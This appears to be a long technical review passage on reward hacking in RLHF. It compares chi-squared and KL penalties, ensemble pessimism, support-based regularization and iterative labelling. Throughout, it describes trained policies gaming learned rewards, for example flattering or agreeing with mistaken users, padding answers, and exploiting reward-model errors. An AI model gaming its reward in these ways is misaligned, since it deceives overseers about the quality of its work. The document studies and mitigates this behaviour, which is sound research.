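A chi-squared penalty avoids the logarithm. It replaces the KL divergence with (*C* − 1)/2, where *C* is the policy's coverage coefficient. The earlier limit on the average error, √(*C*ε²), shows why this is a form of pessimism. The square root of a product is at most the average of its two factors, so for any penalty weight β,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \frac{\beta}{2}\,C - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

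The last term is the same for every policy, so training with the chi-squared penalty maximizes a lower bound on the true reward without estimating the uncertainty of individual responses. With the best choice of β, the loss is at most 2√(*C*<sub>c</sub>ε²), where *C*<sub>c</sub> is the comparator's coverage coefficient. No algorithm can improve this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

Under a KL penalty, the probability of a response grows exponentially with its score. Under a chi-squared penalty, it grows only in a straight line:

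$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\; \frac{\hat r(y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the three-arm example with β = 1, the two penalties lead to very different policies as the bad arm 3's learned lead over the good arm 1 grows.

| Learned lead of arm 3 over arm 1 | Probability of arm 3, KL penalty | Probability of arm 3, chi-squared penalty |
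|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 97% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 99.98% | 1.6% |

With a lead of 10 points, the policy under the chi-squared penalty still chooses arm 1 in 74% of cases. The penalty's protection is limited, because a lead of 1,000 points would make this policy choose arm 3 every time.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overfitting. They add a chi-squared penalty to DPO by changing one line of the method. The resulting algorithm, χPO, requires the data to cover only the policy it is compared against, whereas DPO requires the data to cover every policy.

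In tasks with many steps, penalizing unusual actions may not be enough, because small changes in behaviour can add up. Suppose a driving policy has a 1% chance at each step of turning onto an unfamiliar road and never returning. Its actions are almost the same as the reference policy's, but after 100 steps it has a 63% chance of being on an unfamiliar road. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore applies the chi-squared penalty to differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. A separate network, trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, estimates these differences. In several environments designed to provoke reward hacking, penalizing differences in visits produced a higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions. The chi-squared version also often did better than the KL version and was less sensitive to the penalty weight.

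### Choosing less greedily than best-of-N

The chi-squared penalty also works without training. In their study of best-of-N, Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, which draws N responses from the reference policy. It gives each response a weight of max{0, (*r̂* − λ)/β}, with λ set so that the weights average one. It then goes through the responses, accepting each with probability proportional to its weight, and stops when it accepts one.

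Suppose four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3. With β = 1, λ is 2/3, and the method returns them with probabilities of about 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. Best-of-4 would always return the response that scores 3. Lowering β shifts probability toward higher-scoring responses, and in this example the method also returns only the top one when β is 0.25 or less.

Best-of-N uses a single setting, N, to control both how many responses the system considers and how hard it selects among them. Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems, even with the best N, the loss shrinks only as ε<sup>2/3</sup>, where ε is the reward model's typical error. InferenceTimePessimism's loss shrinks in proportion to ε, and drawing more responses never pushes it above its guaranteed limit. Sampling the same way under a KL penalty would be impractical because, with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, it could take around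 *e*<sup>20</sup> samples, or nearly 500 million. With its chi-squared penalty, InferenceTimePessimism needs on the order of 20, apart from a logarithmic factor.

They tested the method on three sets of questions with right and wrong answers, using the small language model Phi-3-Mini and four public reward models. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

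| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | 13.1 | 12.4 |

Pessimism prevented the harm done by the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. Across the three sets of questions, it had the higher average in 8 of 12 comparisons, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed N at 8,192. A well-chosen smaller N might have closed much of the gap.

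These results are ambiguous evidence about the cause of reward hacking. The derivation of the chi-squared penalty uses only the average error and the density ratios, so the penalty protects against errors of any origin. Because all the candidates came from the reference policy, the method worked by selecting less aggressively, a remedy that also follows from the selection view.

### Using disagreement within an ensemble

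To penalize some responses more than others, a method needs an estimate of uncertainty for each response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, took it from five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, and the average minus a multiple of the variance,

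$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Here *k* is the number of reward models, *r̄* is their average score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Using the minimum score prevents an overestimate as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In half the tests, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human judges. They ran best-of-N up to N = 12,500 with 44-million-parameter reward models. Compared with single reward models, the ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization. The simple average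 did, but only with noisy labels.

Under reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

With clean labels, much of the benefit came from averaging, which the selection view also predicts. In the earlier model of equally noisy scores, averaging five reward models with independent noise raises the average true reward of best-of-1,000 from 2.29 to 2.96 without any penalty for uncertainty. The results with noisy labels are better evidence for pessimism, because averaging alone wasn't enough. But reversing labels at random doesn't imitate biased judges. A response that always won before the reversals would still win 75% of its comparisons afterward, so the reward model could still learn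 that it was better.

### One formula for the ensemble rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They describe the reward of each response by a probability distribution instead of a single score. An imaginary adversary may shift that distribution towards low rewards, but pays β times the KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The worst the adversary can do gives the response an effective reward of

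$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

For simplicity, β here is the same as in the policy's KL penalty. When β is very large, the adversary can change nothing and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, it gives the minimum. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the formula becomes exactly μ − σ²/(2β). The KL weight then determines the variance penalty, which can no longer be chosen freely.

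Suppose one response has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. With β = 1, their effective rewards are 1.875 and 1. The safer response has the higher effective reward until β exceeds 1.875, when the riskier one overtakes it.

The normal approximation can fail when a few ensemble members give a very low score to a response that the others score highly. Suppose eight of ten reward models score it 3 and two score it −1. The mean is then 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

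| β | Exact effective reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

In the last row, the approximation gives a score far below the lowest score from any member. The variance is also hard to estimate from five members, with a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues stress that the variance helps only if it tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty.

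Uncertainty doesn't have to lower the score. One Bayesian derivation leads to β ln E[*e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>] instead of the adversarial formula. In the normal case this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty raises the score. Pessimism is therefore a choice to guard against the worst case. If the two means in the example were correct on average, choosing the safer response would lose 1 point on average. Pessimism helps if high but uncertain scores tend to be overestimates, which is likely when responses are selected for high scores, unless the scores already account for that selection.

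### Ruling out text that the data doesn't support

Ensembles and distance penalties lower the scores of familiar responses too, at least a little. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, try to penalize only what lies outside the data. Their reward model has a second output that predicts the next token, trained on the responses in the comparison data. A token counts as supported if this output gives it a probability above zero. (Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the method needs a small positive threshold.)

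During reinforcement learning, the value function gives every unsupported token the lowest possible value. A supported token also loses value if the policy often follows it with unsupported ones. For example, suppose the policy picks an unsupported continuation 20% of the time after some supported token. If the supported continuations are worth 2 and the lowest value is −5, the token is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−5) = 0.6, ignoring any discount for later rewards. Once the policy stops picking unsupported continuations, the token's value rises to 2. Dai and colleagues prove that this process converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

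They first checked whether support predicts the reward model's accuracy. They collected responses written throughout training, paired each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, and used a gold model to decide which was better. The reward model ranked 75.9% of pairs correctly when the responses were supported, about the same as on ordinary test data, and 58.1% when the responses contained unsupported tokens.

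Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. With their method, the true reward kept rising alongside the learned reward at all three sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, and the number of unsupported tokens in their responses rose sharply as they did. These alternatives included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models combined by the minimum or the variance penalty. Dai and colleagues' method also avoided overoptimization at KL divergences where policies with a KL penalty had already declined.

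This is the best evidence for the coverage view among these experiments. The policy moved far from its starting point and kept optimizing the same reward model, but it didn't hack the reward when it stayed within supported text. The reward model still misranked about a quarter of supported pairs, but the policy did not exploit those errors in these runs.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Unsupported responses became more common late in training, when the policy had also had more time to find overrated responses, so selection may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The gold model's labels also contain no human bias. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model and may not work for prompts unlike any in the comparison data, because such prompts may have no supported responses.

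### Preferring familiar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a second, smaller network to measure how unfamiliar a response is. The network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy, so its predictions should be worse on unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each response's score and returns the response with the highest result. Curiosity-driven exploration uses the same kind of error as a bonus.

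*From Curiosity to Caution* trained its predictor only on responses to GSM8K problems, then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The policy had 3 billion parameters, and the main reward model came from OpenAssistant. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any N, followed by accuracy at N = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
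|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and still helped on the two unfamiliar tests. But on those two tests, it worked best without the reward model, when the system returns the response that looks most familiar. There is then no reward to correct, so familiarity must itself help predict whether an answer is correct.

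In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, although it ignored the required format. With the penalty, that answer fell to 996th, and a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th to first. This suggests that the penalty can raise accuracy by favoring familiar formatting, and such a gain is only weak evidence about where the reward model's errors come from.

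The penalty also measures data coverage only indirectly. OpenAssistant had trained the reward model separately, and the predictor learned from the policy's own responses as a stand-in for the reward model's training data. A response can be typical of the policy and still be unlike anything in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

### Good responses that pessimism rejects

Critics of pessimism object that a policy can't discover better responses if it avoids everything unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* raises this objection to InferenceTimePessimism, calling it too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to score them incorrectly. InferenceTimePessimism also rarely beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

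Defenders of the penalty can reply that some of this loss is unavoidable. No algorithm can tell whether the rare style in the earlier example is very good or very bad, and avoiding it at least keeps the policy as good as the comparators that the data covers. Jin and colleagues describe a pessimistic policy as the "best effort" that a dataset allows, but their result concerns the worst case. A reward model may extrapolate correctly to a new kind of response, and the penalty then prevents a real improvement.

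The methods differ in how much they throw away. The support rule leaves familiar text untouched but forbids unsupported tokens however good they might be. Pan and colleagues propose a gentler rule for training methods that compare several responses to the same prompt. It multiplies each response's deviation from the group's average score by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

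where the numerator is the estimated variation in true quality and the noise term comes from the width of the response's interval. If the noise variance is three times the signal variance, the response has a quarter of its usual influence. A high but uncertain score then pushes the policy only weakly towards the response, instead of pushing it away. Pan and colleagues haven't tested this rule in policy training, so it is unclear whether the weaker push prevents reward hacking or only delays it.

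### Errors that a penalty can't remove

A more serious objection is that pessimism protects only against errors that the uncertainty estimate covers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in simple simulated tasks, but explicitly assumes that a reward's expected error is no larger than some increasing function of the disagreement among models and annotators. When judges consistently prefer the wrong answer, there may be little disagreement of either kind.

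In the earlier example of 10,000 comparisons by judges who favour agreement with mistaken users, subtracting even ten standard errors would remove only 0.2 points of the 1.41-point error. With β = 0.1, the policy agreed 98% of the time under the KL penalty, and would agree 100% of the time under a chi-squared penalty of the same weight. Always agreeing gains 0.20 points in learned reward and incurs a chi-squared penalty of only 0.05 points, because the reference policy already agreed in half of its answers.

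The support rule wouldn't help either, since sentences that agree with users are common in the data. It might even permit some extreme responses, because a padded answer can be longer than any in the comparisons even though each of its tokens is a normal continuation of the text before it. Ensembles also miss any mistake that all their members share.

Pessimism, which penalizes thinly covered responses, can't prevent all reward hacking. If the labels are biased, it guarantees good performance according to the biased reward, and developers must fix the labels separately. Its defenders usually reply, fairly, that it was never meant to correct judges.

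### Inferring the cause from the cure

A penalty on thinly covered responses may prevent reward hacking even if thin coverage didn't cause the reward model's errors, because almost any restraint on the policy weakens selection for high reward, and familiar responses may simply be better. A failed penalty is equally hard to interpret, because the errors may lie in well-covered responses or the penalty may measure coverage badly.

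Shuffling the uncertainty estimates among responses with similar learned rewards could separate these explanations. The shuffled penalty would have the same size and spread but no connection to coverage. If the original penalty worked much better, its benefit would have to come from penalizing the right responses.

In the simplest selection model, there is no such advantage, because every score is equally noisy and a penalty only adds noise. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1, an irrelevant penalty with a variance of 1 would lower the average true reward of best-of-1,000 from 2.29 to 1.87. The original penalty should also do no better than the shuffled one against errors that judges and reward models share, unless the mistaken responses happen to be rare.

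A comparison in *From Curiosity to Caution* comes close to this test. The researchers replaced the reward model's features with those of a randomly initialized network, which also produces larger prediction errors on unfamiliar inputs but has learned nothing about quality. On GSM8K with N = 512, the original penalty raised accuracy from 71.2% to as much as 81.0%, while the version with random features reached at most 74.9%. Adding a penalty of any kind therefore explains less than half of the gain. But the reward model's features may detect bad formatting as well as thin coverage. A predictor that matched those features more closely also gave slightly worse results, because it predicted the features of unusual responses well too.

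## Does gathering data where coverage is thin prevent reward hacking?

A penalty keeps the policy away from thinly covered responses, but developers can also let the policy write such responses and have judges compare them. If reward hacking comes mainly from missing data, training the reward model on these comparisons should stop it. This should help much less if the judges prefer the wrong responses, because the new labels would contain the same mistake.

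### Early tests in video games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled RLHF up to deep neural networks, included an early test. Agents learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots from comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. Judges normally compared new clips throughout training, so the reward model learned about new behaviour as the agent developed it. In one variant, all the comparisons came from the start of training. The labels in this test were correct because they came from the game's own score.

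The variant did poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximizing this part led to bizarre behaviour. An untrained agent loses most of its points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and very few scored.

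In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a harder case, in which the reward model had already seen good play. They trained agents on nine games, using demonstrations by an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons per game, spread throughout training. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

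The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and its learned reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued, scores sometimes dropped for a while, especially if the labels were noisy, but annotators could mark down an exploit as soon as the agent used it often.

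These results fit the coverage view well, because the comparisons covered the first agent's behaviour as it improved, and the second agent found behaviour that they didn't cover. The selection view can also explain the results. Training against a frozen model gives an agent time to find the model's largest overestimates, while continued labelling retests the behaviour that the agent picked for its high score. A second, independent judgment would not share these overestimates, even if the behaviour were ordinary.

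### Repeated rounds of labelling

With language models, developers can gather new data in rounds. They collect comparisons of the current policy's responses, train a new reward model, optimize the policy against it and start again.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their scaling law implies for this procedure. In one round of reinforcement learning, a policy that moves a distance *d* (the square root of the KL divergence) gains *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*) in true reward. Suppose that *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, that these distances add up, and that *a* and *b* stay the same from round to round. Each round then gains (*d*/*k*)(*a* − *b* ln(*d*/*k*)), and the total is

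$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\,\ln k$$

The last term is the benefit of working in rounds. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, a policy that moves a distance of 7.4 (about 55 nats) in a single round gains nothing. Covering the same distance in two rounds gains 2.6, and in four rounds 5.1. Each further doubling of the number of rounds adds another 2.6.

The extra term contains *b* but not *a*. *b* governs the decline that Gao and colleagues attribute to extrapolation. They link *a* to ordinary noise, which makes the true reward rise more slowly than the learned reward from the start. New rounds don't reduce this loss, because each new reward model is about as noisy as the last and the policy selects a new set of overestimates.

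The formula can't hold for every number of rounds. If developers stopped each round at its peak, the total gain would grow without limit, in proportion to the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short, and they left their assumptions for others to test.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of responses that the latest policy had written to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million.

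The gap between learned and true reward narrowed over the rounds. After one round, policies that moved more than about 200 nats fell to a negative true reward. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the initial model kept a positive true reward even at large distances. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained under every design. The ln *k* term also predicts diminishing returns, but four rounds are too few to test its exact form.

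Pooling the comparisons from all four rounds worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data, so this result alone doesn't show that the source of the data mattered. A second version trained the reward model only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, and still prevented the collapse. The new comparisons were therefore more useful than the same number from the initial policy, as the coverage view predicts. Wolf and colleagues also compared the overall distributions of learned and true rewards. In every round, the two diverged again once the policy's responses no longer resembled those in the latest comparisons.

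Missing data wasn't the only limit, however. Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to better policies than those with 70 million.

New data also failed to fix policies that had already gone wrong. The average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds when each round continued from the previous round's policy. Restarting each round from the initial model, with comparisons chosen in the same way, improved the results every time. Wolf and colleagues blame the prolonged optimization, which had made the policy's output less varied and left later rounds with little variation to work with. Restarting avoids this problem, but the policy must then relearn everything useful from earlier rounds.

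### Choosing which responses to compare

Judges' time is limited, so developers have tried giving them the pairs about which the reward model is most uncertain, but in three studies this did not reliably beat choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as the judges would compare, and sent them the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than random choice. Ibarz and colleagues saw no improvement and went back to choosing at random, and Gleave and Irving later found no improvement with language models.

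One possible reason is that disagreement may be greatest over behaviour the policy would never choose. An error leads to reward hacking only if the response also scores highly.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, search for high scores as well as disagreement. Their method first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to invent sequences of behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe before any agent has tried it. Each invented sequence τ maximizes

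$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau)$$

where *p*(τ) measures how realistic the sequence is and *J*(τ) how useful its labels should be. The method uses four versions of *J* in turn:

- disagreement within an ensemble of reward models
- high predicted reward
- low predicted reward
- distance from the sequences that the user has already labelled

Searching for high predicted reward exposes reward hacking early. The user sees the behaviour that the reward model scores highest and can mark it down before an agent learns it. The weight λ needs careful tuning, because a low value can produce sequences the user can't understand, while a high one rules out anything surprising.

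In a simple navigation task with simulated users, the resulting reward model recognized every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. Methods adapted from earlier work didn't learn about any of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. This is close to an ideal case for the coverage view, because the harmful states were missing from the other methods' data and the simulated user could identify them.

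People can also supply missing behaviour by demonstrating it. In the game Q\*bert, Ibarz and colleagues got better results from expert demonstrations plus 1,100 comparisons than from 6,800 comparisons alone. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. Judges can't teach a reward model about parts of a game that the agent never reaches. But the demonstrations also trained the policy directly, so better coverage may account for only part of the improvement.

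For language models, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, search for overrated responses directly. They use reinforcement learning to train a separate, adversarial policy against two reward models. The first is the target, and the second serves as a check on it. As long as the target gives a response a higher score than the average ordinary response to the same prompt, the adversarial policy receives

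$$r_{\text{target}}(y) - \lambda\, r_{\text{check}}(y)$$

with λ usually greater than 1. It therefore learns to write text that the target scores highly and the check scores very low. The researchers keep the responses with an unusually large difference and pair each one with an above-average ordinary response, which they label as the better of the two without asking anyone. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and repeat the search.

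In a test with a gold model, the search found, for all 128 test prompts, a response that the target scored above average and the gold model scored at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. A policy trained against the target with ordinary optimization, for three times the optimal length, produced such responses on only 1.3% of the prompts. The search also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading public reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

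After two rounds of retraining, the search no longer worked. Bukharin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning against the new reward models could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. The method needs no new human labels, which is fewer than any other method described here needs.

These results are good evidence that some exploitable errors come from gaps in the data, since adding fairly few examples removed them. But responses with random text in the middle are much stranger than a typical padded or flattering answer. The search also misses any error that both reward models share, and a different kind of search might still find exploitable errors in the retrained model.

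The automatic labels can also be wrong, because they mark every unusual response on which the two models disagree as bad. If the search succeeds 80% of the time, up to a fifth of the responses it finds may be no worse than the ordinary ones, and labelling them as worse would introduce a new error into the reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that the difference between the two reward models was almost unrelated to the gold score among ordinary responses (correlation −0.05), but had a correlation of −0.70 with it among the adversarial responses. Disagreement may indicate poor quality only when it is extreme. A random sample from the policy contains few extreme cases, which could explain why choosing ordinary pairs by disagreement helps so little.

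### Reweighting the old comparisons

New labels may be unnecessary if the old ones already contain the missing information. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also tried their reweighting method on language models. They multiply the loss on each old comparison, between responses A and B, by a weight based on

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}$$

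Comparisons that the new policy would be likely to generate then count for more.

Training proceeds in stages of 100,000 samples. After each stage, the researchers train a reward model with the new weights and reset the value function. They also compute the KL penalty relative to the policy at the start of the new stage instead of the initial policy.

In the main test, a policy with 1 billion parameters summarized Reddit posts, and a gold model compared its summaries with reference summaries. Ordinary reinforcement learning won 62.9% of these comparisons, averaged over three random seeds. The new method won 71.4% with two stages and 73.6% with three. It used no new labels and took about 19% more computing time.

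This looks like strong evidence that the old data was sufficient and the reward model had merely used it badly. But the weights that produced these results were almost equal. Raw weights can differ by enormous factors, which would let a few comparisons dominate the fit, so Ackermann and colleagues cap them at 10 and then raise them to the power 0.001:

$$w_{\text{final}} = \left(\frac{w}{0.9 + 0.1\,w}\right)^{0.001}$$

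| Probability of the pair under the new policy, relative to the old one | Weight after the cap | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| *e*<sup>20</sup> (about 500 million) times higher | 10 | 1.002 |
| The same | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 times lower | 0.001 | 0.993 |
| *e*<sup>50</sup> times lower | 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 0.951 |

No comparison can have a weight more than 0.23% above normal, and one that the new policy would essentially never generate still has 95% of the normal weight. The refitted reward model therefore has almost the same training objective as the original. Ackermann and colleagues justify the exponent by saying that it roughly averages the density ratio over the tokens of a response. But averaging over two responses of 106 tokens each would require an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005, which is five times the one they used.

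They also tested parts of the method separately, with one random seed:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| With the value function reset | 60.0% |
| With the KL reference moved, same reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone produced 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained. The other 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds in the main test, where the standard deviation was about 3 points. Moving the reference also produced about two thirds of the three-stage method's larger gain.

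Stronger reweighting didn't help consistently either. Exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend. An exponent of 0.03 would reduce the last weight in the table to about 0.22, a substantial correction. Its win rate was 72.2%, compared with 74.3% for 0.001.

The reweighting itself therefore seems to explain little of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues don't report a run that retrains the reward model with exactly equal weights, which would settle the question. Such a run might also do well, because a retrained model could have somewhat different random errors, and a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would no longer benefit from them.

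The improvement from moving the KL reference is hard to explain on the simplest coverage view. The policy could move further from the data with the same reward model, yet its true reward rose. The original penalty was probably so strong that ordinary training stalled before it did much reward hacking. Weakening the penalty directly also helped, though not as much as the full method. These results don't refute the theoretical argument for reweighting. The correction worked well in the earlier two-dimensional example, which used the raw weights.

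Huang and colleagues also update the reward model without new human labels in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Their reward model receives the policy's internal representation of each response as an extra input. During training, the method labels the highest-scoring response to each prompt as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. The win rate on a standard chatbot benchmark was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. These labels come from the reward model's own scores, so they contain no new information about what people want. If the reward model overrates a flattering answer and ranks it first, the update will reinforce the error. The improvement must come from better use of what the reward model and the policy had already learned.

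### Costs, rare failures and mistaken judges

Continued labelling was cheap in the early experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Judging text can take far longer. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes for each question about a story, and 5,000 judgments at that rate would take 250 hours. A developer who works in rounds has to pay for new labels each time. Aouad and colleagues also found that true reward grows only about logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so each additional comparison helps less.

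Judges need to see only the responses the policy writes, so the enormous number of possible responses is not as large an obstacle as it might be. But a random sample usually reveals only the common exploits. A round of 1,000 comparisons contains 2,000 responses. An exploit found in 1% of the policy's responses will appear about 20 times, which may be enough to correct it. One found in 1 of every 10,000 responses will be missing from 82% of such samples. This hardly matters if the response is merely useless, but a rare response that does serious harm could survive many rounds. Targeted searches like those of Reddy and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues are better suited to finding it.

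Most of these experiments took their labels from a game score, a simulated user or a gold model, so they show what new data can do when the labels are correct. Ibarz and colleagues also used human annotators, who labelled new clips throughout training. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the human labels led to clearly worse results than labels from the game score. The annotators tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The reward model learned to reward this behaviour for its own sake, and the agents got stuck repeating it. Part of the difference in Montezuma's Revenge came from a disagreement about the goal, because the annotators penalized the character's death and the game score didn't.

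Another round of comparisons wouldn't help in the earlier example, where judges favour agreeing with mistaken users. The trained policy agrees 98% of the time, so only about 390 of 10,000 new comparisons of its responses would pair a response that agrees with one that corrects the user. The judges would still prefer the agreeing response in 60% of these, and the new reward model would learn the same mistake.
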